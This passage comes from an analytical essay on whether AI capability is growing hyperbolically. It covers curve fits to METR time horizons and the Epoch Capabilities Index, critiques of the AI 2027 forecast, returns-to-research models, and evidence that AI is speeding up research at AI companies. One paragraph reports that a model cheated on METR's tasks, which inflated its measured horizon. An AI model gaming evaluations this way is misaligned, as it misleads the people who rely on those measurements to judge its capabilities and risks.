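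For doubling-sized improvements with B = 0.39, the random waits blur the pattern almost completely, leaving a ripple of about 3.4 × 10^−15 of the average density. The ripple reaches about 0.3% when each improvement makes progress 3.3 times as fast, and 11% when each makes it ten times as fast. For the ratios between successive cycles that analysts usually accept in bubble fits, 1.6 to 2.8, the ripple would be below 0.1%. It also appears only in an average over many histories, each aligned on its own explosion date, so an observer inside a single history could not use it to find t_c.

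## What fits to AI capability data show

Two measures of AI capability have run long enough to test for acceleration: the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both began rising faster in 2024. A hyperbola can describe this change, but so can a single increase in the rate of improvement. The tests are becoming too easy for AI systems, which makes it hard to determine which description is right.

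### Time horizons since 2019

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, against the clock. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time t:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The AI's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The constant β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

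In the first results, the best models' task-completion time horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted those data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks in its test from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). The trends include only models that set a record when they came out, 17 on the old tasks and 11 on the new ones. The table gives doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR reports them.

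| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (old estimates before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter when the window starts later, as expected for hyperbolic growth. But the new tasks also made the recent trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

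The next table lists recent record-setting models, with values from METR's data file as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
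| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

These results allow a small out-of-sample test. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours to April 2026 gives 7.9 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 10 hours with 131 days and 14 hours with 89 days. The measured value was 17.4 hours. Its uncertainty interval includes the two higher forecasts and narrowly excludes the 7.9-hour one.

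Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend were too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a record time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

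METR has struggled to extend the series since April. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's page warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Cheating became another problem in June, when METR (2026) detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested in the same setup. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it drops those runs and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR regards none of these figures as robust.

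### How much the newest points depend on the analysis

The evidence for a bend comes largely from the last few models, whose estimates also change most when the analysis changes. METR (2026) examined its own analysis choices in a March review. Few of METR's tasks are long, and none takes more than 30 hours. For most tasks over 8 hours, METR has only an estimate of how long people need.

A model's fitted horizon can also fall when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Failures on longer tasks can instead lower the horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet received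 a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

Dropping the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7.2 hours, while most other models stay within 5–10% of their old values. A rise from 4.9 to 12 hours in two and a half months implies a doubling every two months, whereas a rise to 7.2 hours implies a doubling every four and a half months, close to the trend since 2023. METR found no sign that the model had memorized the tasks and suspects that a handful of them strongly affect the estimate.

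Noise in the task lengths also adds to the bend. The tasks that seem longest are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% but makes little difference to models older than Opus 4.5. Most reasonable changes therefore remove some of the bend, though the results stay within METR's wide intervals.

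The estimate of the average pace is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

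*Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, fits an S-curve to METR's horizons and finds that the fastest growth is already over. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it is steepest, so it can at most double after that. The measured record nearly tripled between December 2025 and April 2026, which counts against any logistic curve that had passed its steepest point by December. But the bottom of the April interval, 8.5 hours, would still be compatible with such a curve.

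### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI first fitted the best scores with a straight line that changes slope once. The slope was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though Epoch AI cautioned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. For METR's horizons, it reports a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024. A later Epoch AI fit separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the others. In this fit, the best score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

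That line may already be too slow. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the record would reach 174 in the spring of 2027. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, already shows 174 in 2026, at least 5 points above the line. Single models' scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only a hint of a further speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found signs of one, estimating that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

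A stricter test compares many curves on data that was not used to fit them. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data in each of four series and scored their forecasts for the following six months. It then added one observation and repeated the process. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, forecast best on the index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several accelerating curves also did well. A single straight line forecast best on the fourth series, the WeirdML index, which has a short baseline.

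The pair of lines had an advantage because Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models were the important category. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line. The hyperbola Epoch AI tested was also unusual. For METR's horizons, Epoch AI fitted it to their logarithm, which makes the hours themselves explode even faster than an ordinary hyperbola does. The eight curves compared did not include a hyperbola with a small, constant feedback exponent, though one of these was already well known in AI forecasting.

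### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its timelines forecast extrapolates METR's horizons to the point where AI could do the work of the best programmers. The forecast includes options for exponential growth and for superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

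If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next take 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to

4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

This is the same hyperbola as in the earlier comparison with noisy steady growth, on a faster clock. Each doubling multiplies the time left by 0.9, so 2^(−B) = 0.9 and B ≈ 0.15. The horizon after t months is

H = H₀·(1 − t/40)^(−6.58)

The feedback is much weaker than in most fits to population or world output, but the singularity still comes within three and a half years because growth starts so fast.

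The blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. One objection was that the result hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. Under the forecast's formula, a curve that starts at a horizon of one hour reaches a working month (167 hours) after 22 months. If it starts at one second, which is 3,600 times shorter, it gets there after 35 months. With a fixed doubling time of 4 months, the lower start would add almost four years instead of 13 months. titotal also thought there was little support for this curve, and offered six different stories that fit the same data.

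The forecasters corrected some errors but kept the idea of shrinking doublings. They argued that an AI able to finish tasks of any length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than an exponential. This is a fair argument for some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% over 3%, or assuming that the acceleration had begun by 2025. Their revised model, released at the end of 2025, shrinks the amount of progress in computing and algorithms that each doubling requires, rather than the calendar time it takes. It put full automation of coding later than the original forecast had.

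To show how the original curve has done since, the table compares both options with the measured record. Both start from OpenAI's o3, which had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes in April 2025, and their first doubling takes 4 months.

| Date | Doublings shrink by 10% | Doublings stay at 4 months | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | 1.4 h | 1.3 h | 1.1 h (0.5–2.2) |
| Apr 2026 | 3.5 h | 2.7 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |
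| Dec 2026 | 32 h | 11 h | none |
| Apr 2027 | 138 h | 21 h | |
| Oct 2027 | 3,000 h | 60 h | |
| Apr 2028 | 1.3 million h | 171 h | |
| Aug 2028 | infinite | 341 h | |

The comparison is rough because the starting value comes from METR's old tasks and the measured values come from its new ones. Even so, both options matched the measurements well for a year, and neither was clearly better. Their predictions now differ by a factor of three, but the higher one has passed 30 hours, the upper limit of METR's tasks.

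The scenario's own line was steeper and less accurate. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, one reader noted that the superexponential line reached 4 hours at the end of 2025 and doubted that any model would get there. The best measured value that December was 66 minutes, and the record was still below 4 hours the following April.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap by using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The 80% horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times as long as those from the two companies' data. But METR-style horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' horizons, so most of the gap comes from the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real ones. The remaining factor of about three is roughly the scenario's lead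 over METR's extrapolated trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, instead compares the scenario with the speed-up of research at Anthropic, and puts reality several months ahead.

### Hyperbolas fitted directly

In August 2025 a forum post reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's time horizons far better than an exponential. The analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors in hours. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, because a fit to logarithms can leave large errors in hours for the longest horizons. When both curves were fitted to the horizons themselves, the exponential's squared error was about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both were fitted to logarithms, and the analyst accepted the correction.

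An example from early 2026 is partly a joke. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a blog post with a countdown to the millisecond, fits

y = k/(t_c − t) + c

to five series: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written with the assistant Copilot, and the number of preprints about "emergent" AI behaviour. Fitting all five together pushed t_c to whatever latest date the search allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line. The post therefore counts a series as hyperbolic only if its fit is best at some finite t_c and gets worse on both sides. Only the preprints passed, with a singularity in 2034. The conclusion, delivered tongue in cheek, is that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are "freaking out" ever faster.

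Most of the other series had little chance of passing the test. MMLU scores are close to their maximum of 100%. The post takes the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth. Copilot's share has two data points, which a curve with two free constants fits perfectly. A reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, but correcting them did not change the predicted date by even a millisecond.

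The series that passed is weaker evidence for a singularity than the countdown implies, because the test compared the hyperbola only with a straight line, and exponential data would also have passed. With k and c free, the hyperbola matches the slope and curvature of exponential growth at rate g if its singularity lies 2/g ahead. A count of papers that doubles every two years has g = 0.35 a year, so the fit would place the singularity about six years after the middle of the data, and that date would move later as new data arrived.

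### Curvature depends on the scale

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike population or dollars, where a doubling has a definite meaning. An analyst can therefore make a capability series curve upward or downward by choosing how to express it, for example by taking its logarithm.

Suppose an AI works through a task in steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the AI gets through 20 steps 36% of the time, and its 50% horizon is 13.5 steps. Suppose the error rate then falls by one percentage point every six months.

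| Month | Errors per 100 steps | 50% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 17 |
| 12 | 3 | 23 |
| 18 | 2 | 34 |
| 24 | 1 | 69 |
| 30 | 0 | infinite |

The same machine's error rate follows a straight line, while its horizon is very nearly a simple hyperbola with a singularity in month 30. Rescaling can also turn an exponential into a hyperbola. If a score y starts at 1 and doubles every year, the rescaled score 1/(100 − y) ranks models in the same order but becomes infinite after 6.6 years.

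People also fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops below theirs. As the AI's success curve flattens, this horizon can also reach infinity at a finite date. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, discusses horizons of this kind, and the figure in its title is about 840,000 years. Its author suspects that extrapolating the overall horizon makes more sense than relying on the noisy trend in slopes.

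Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, exponential growth in a score doesn't show that the underlying ability is growing exponentially. This argument is persuasive for general ability, but the time horizon still has some meaning in itself because the length of task an AI can finish matters to anyone deciding what work to give it.

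Even so, one doubling of the horizon may be much harder than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The record horizon was about 3.5 minutes in early 2023 and an hour in early 2025, so it crossed the easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024. It has risen at least as fast since then, even though difficulty now increases more steeply with task length. On Fithian's scale, the recent acceleration would be stronger than it looks in METR's chart.

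### One speed-up or many

Plotting only record-setting models can by itself create some apparent acceleration. If companies release models more often, the top score comes from a larger batch and is more likely to be a lucky one. Suppose each measured horizon could be off by a factor of two either way, about the size of METR's intervals, and the errors were independent. The longest measured horizon among 16 equally able models would then be about 0.4 doublings higher, on average, than the longest among 4. The real effect is smaller, because the models are tested on the same tasks and share some of the error. Epoch AI repeated its comparison using the main numbered releases of three companies, whether or not they set records, and reached the same overall conclusions.

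A shared cause could still explain why both series sped up in 2024. Lewis notes that companies and benchmark designers respond to one another, so the two series may agree because of a shared measurement flaw and may not be independent evidence of acceleration. The series that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results. Progress in other areas may not have changed pace.

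The speed-up, if it is real, could be a single jump rather than a steady acceleration. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These figures fit either steady acceleration or one break in October 2024, because nine months at 210 days per doubling followed by three months at 135 give an average of 184 days for 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges the same ambiguity, since its method for detecting accelerations looks for one break and real accelerations might be more continuous.

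Later results are inconclusive. From Opus 4.5 to the early Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon doubled about every 73 days, which would be a second speed-up. But the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's horizon alone is consistent with doubling times from 38 to 170 days, so the pace of 2025 could have continued. In the earlier comparison, a hyperbola with the same exponent as the *AI 2027* curve became distinguishable from noisy steady growth only after nearly six doublings. METR's record horizon doubled about four times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Mythos Preview. Two more doublings would take it to about 70 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in METR's set.

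## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, but the shape of the curve is not enough to determine why. Companies have also bought more computers and hired more researchers, and either would speed up progress. Hyperbolic growth requires a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces still better AI. Economists describe this loop with an equation whose outcome depends on whether a ratio called the returns to research is above 1. Researchers have estimated this ratio from past data, and since 2025 they have also looked for the loop inside AI companies.

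### The idea production function

The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

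growth rate of A = E^λ/A^β

With constant effort, growth slows as A rises. Growth is steady only if effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, and A then doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to A. Writing E = kA gives

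growth rate of A = k^λ·A^(λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic model with B = λ − β, and B is positive exactly when r is above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues use central values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.386 and B is 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises its growth rate by 31%.

An r below 1 rules out a singularity, but progress could still become very fast. Suppose λ is 1, β is 1.25 and software has been doubling once a year. If automation then raises research effort tenfold, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. Since r is 0.8, each further doubling lowers the growth rate by 16%, but software still doubles almost six times in the first year. The growth rate falls back to its old level after about 13 doublings, a 10,000-fold improvement.

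Progress can therefore accelerate while automation is spreading, whether r is above or below 1. Faster progress shows that AI is helping, but evidence for a singularity would have to show that progress keeps getting faster as capability rises, after AI has taken over the work.

### Estimates of r

If growth has been steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if the computing power needed for a given result halves every 12 months while research effort doubles every 16 months, r is 1.33.

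In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were wide and also included values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warned that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r for three subfields of AI run from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to Dong's (2026) report on their paper for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

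Li and colleagues used a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09 in their model of randomly arriving improvements. That interval leaves a 16% chance that r is below 1 if the uncertainty is normally distributed, and a 25% chance if it is lognormal. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought chose a wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. They also assumed that r would fall as software approached its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in a single year at about 60%, and of more than ten at about 20%.

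All these figures describe research done mainly by people. Applying them to AI researchers assumes that an extra AI researcher adds to progress as an extra person did, and that returns stay the same far beyond the range of the data.

Even a precise estimate of r would not give a date, because steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, and the time to the singularity depends on the difference between them. Halving both of Chan and colleagues' values leaves r at 1.386 but halves B, which moves the singularity in Li and colleagues' example from 17 months away to 33. The central value of λ, 1.40, also looks high. It implies that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas studies of other kinds of research usually find diminishing returns to adding researchers. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers,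 so the estimated effect of adding researchers includes the effect of added computing power.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple equation combines. More capable AI can take over more research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work per unit of computing on tasks it already does. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed computing power and human labour requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Recent data suggest that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is improving right at the threshold rate. The acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than all the other parameters together.

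The loop can also run through the wider economy, since higher output pays for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the research in other sectors. The date depends on those assumptions about automation, and the simulation adds no new evidence about the present.

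### Where the equation stops applying

Ord's August 2026 paper discusses what the equation leaves out. In models of this kind, A usually measures efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply. A singularity in A would therefore be an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but not necessarily in its intelligence. Ord considers this a lower limit on what might happen, because the same labour could also work on making AI more intelligent. But AI's abilities could still have gaps, because much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and unlimited computing may not produce the same success on other problems.

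The choice of scale matters less for this question than it did for the capability charts. If A has a singularity, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date, even though the two curves bend differently beforehand. Measures with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, are exceptions.

The power law is also an assumption. If each AI researcher becomes more productive as others join, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number, growth is double-exponential and has no singularity. Ord thinks this form is plausible, but that even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would change the result.

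Ord gives more weight to the time each round of feedback takes. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, some feedback loops take much longer than others. Ord estimates seconds for an AI to rewrite the software that manages its own work, months to improve the main stage of training, and decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon stop producing gains unless the slower ones kept up.

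Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth would settle at a higher but steady rate. Ord expects progress to level off in a final phase, as the technology approaches a limit. That limit could come from the hardware, the training data, the type of algorithm or intelligence itself.

Ord thinks evidence that returns are above 1 over some range should still raise our confidence in an explosion, but only modestly, because returns could be different elsewhere on the curve. He also warns that the absence of a singularity shouldn't reassure us, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

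### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that several obstacles make sustained acceleration unlikely, and that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. One obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by the early 2010s as in the early 1970s.

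Those figures don't show that r is below 1, however. Research effort increased 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors per chip doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so r was roughly 5. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes to research alone gains that also required ever more expensive factories, but it shows that ideas can become much harder to find while returns stay well above 1. Returns seem to be much lower in the economy as a whole. The US data that Roodman used to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find imply an r of only about one-third if λ is 1.

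Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing often produces only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord replies that the standard chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength. A program that gains the same number of points every year is improving exponentially if strength is measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This weakens the argument from chess, but neither scale measures how much a stronger program would help with research.

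The objection that bottlenecks will limit the speedup is harder to answer. The economist Benjamin Jones writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI does 90% of the work instantly but every project still needs the other 10% at human speed, research can become at most ten times as fast.

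Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, but AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. A standard way to model this is to make effort depend on both labour L and computing C:

E = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, labour and computing cannot fully replace each other. If both start at 1 and computing stays there, unlimited labour can raise effort at most 2-fold when ρ is −1 and 16-fold when ρ is −0.25. Once effort nears this limit, it stops growing with A, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Estimates of r that ignore the limit would then be misleading.

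Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, reply that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments more efficient too, so the same computers could run more of them. This helps only if experiments that use less compute are still informative. If the advantages of some algorithms appear only in very large training runs, researchers would have to keep doing such runs.

Companies could also divert some of the AI labour to other work, such as safety testing. Li and colleagues show that diverting a fixed share does not change B, so it delays the singularity without preventing it. To prevent it when r is 1.386, the share left for improving AI would have to fall by about 18% with every doubling of capability.

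Some researchers accept the loop but still expect it to slow down. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite Thorstad and call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They note that friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before a singularity, but that nobody knows when friction would set in for AI research, which has only begun to be automated. This seems fair, since Thorstad's arguments give good reasons to expect an eventual limit but do not show that it is close.

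### Measurements inside AI companies

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. The factor rises in both years, but by about 54% in the first and an expected 25% in the second.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are not very reliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when using the AI tools of the time, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

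Records of output avoid this problem but are hard to translate into research progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before. In a July note, METR (2026) converted this into a gain in a researcher's overall productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a common economic model gives a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. All the models in the note give a factor above 2, provided the new code is as useful and concise as the old.

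The same reasoning counts against a strict bottleneck. If all research needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, and each had taken half of the time, then even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. But when code is easier to produce, people also try ideas that were not worth testing before, so the added lines may be worth much less than the original ones. The assumptions and conclusion are those of Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, and others at METR disagree with them. Even if Kwa is right, one comparison between two periods shows only that research got faster, not how its speed depends on AI capability.

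Other measures track how much research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models. If that 26% had taken no human time and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have become about 35% faster. The speed-up could be larger only if AI also helped with the remaining work, which it probably does.

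This rapid rise shows that automation is spreading, but the share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing as it did in 2026. The rise also provides no evidence about r, because the share could reach 100% whether returns to research were high or low.

Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure measures only how long the agents ran. OpenAI noted that increased computing power affected the figures and that human direction was still important. By September, its systems were routinely completing research tasks that would have taken its staff days. These results again show more delegation to AI, but they do not measure how much that delegation sped up the improvement of OpenAI's models.

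A software feedback loop matters most if progress has come from better software rather than more computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these make effective computing power grow about 11-fold a year, with algorithms contributing 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a higher estimate they also cite, the contribution is 58%.

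A share of 45% or 58% means that roughly half of the growth comes from the part that AI researchers could improve directly, which makes the software loop more plausible. But even if better algorithms produce much of the gain, finding them could still depend on experiments that need ever more computing, so these shares don't establish the size of r or the strength of the bottleneck.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

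The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

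METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

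Including models from other developers lowered the factor to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier results might understate its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic's models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR also had to consider causes of the acceleration other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The team tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace, and the other causes alone to about 1.2 times. The 80% is a judgement that outsiders cannot check properly, because Anthropic redacted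 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The assessment is good evidence that the speed is higher, but much weaker evidence that it keeps rising. A single increase in late 2025 would give the same factor as a gradual acceleration over the following year. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is also so wide that METR could easily miss a further rise from, say, 1.9 to 2.3. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. This goes beyond what METR measured, although METR reported finding no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months.

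Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI must supply more research labour, more labour must increase total research effort even though computing is limited, and more effort must produce better AI. He sees strong new evidence for the first link, because AI labour grew quickly while capability advanced only about as much as it previously did in two years. He becomes slightly more confident in the second, because progress sped up while training compute kept growing at its usual pace. That evidence does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing, or whether progress would hit a limit at several times its present speed.

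On the third link, Davidson points out that if AI did not cause the faster progress, and staff and computing did not grow faster either, then ordinary research must have become more productive, which also strengthens the loop. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far from certain.

Better measurements would help, especially repeated ones. A second assessment could test whether research had sped up again as the models improved, and by how much per unit of capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. An outside reviewer can also reach a different conclusion from the company's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but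 thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In an earlier paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for indirect signs of a feedback loop. He asked what national statistics should show if computers were about to cause explosive growth, rather than extending the growth curve.

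In his main mechanism, computers become cheap and can easily replace workers, so companies use more and more of them and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Output eventually grows almost in proportion to the stock of computers, and since part of the output pays for more computers, growth accelerates. If computers cannot replace workers easily enough, labour remains a bottleneck and this acceleration does not happen.

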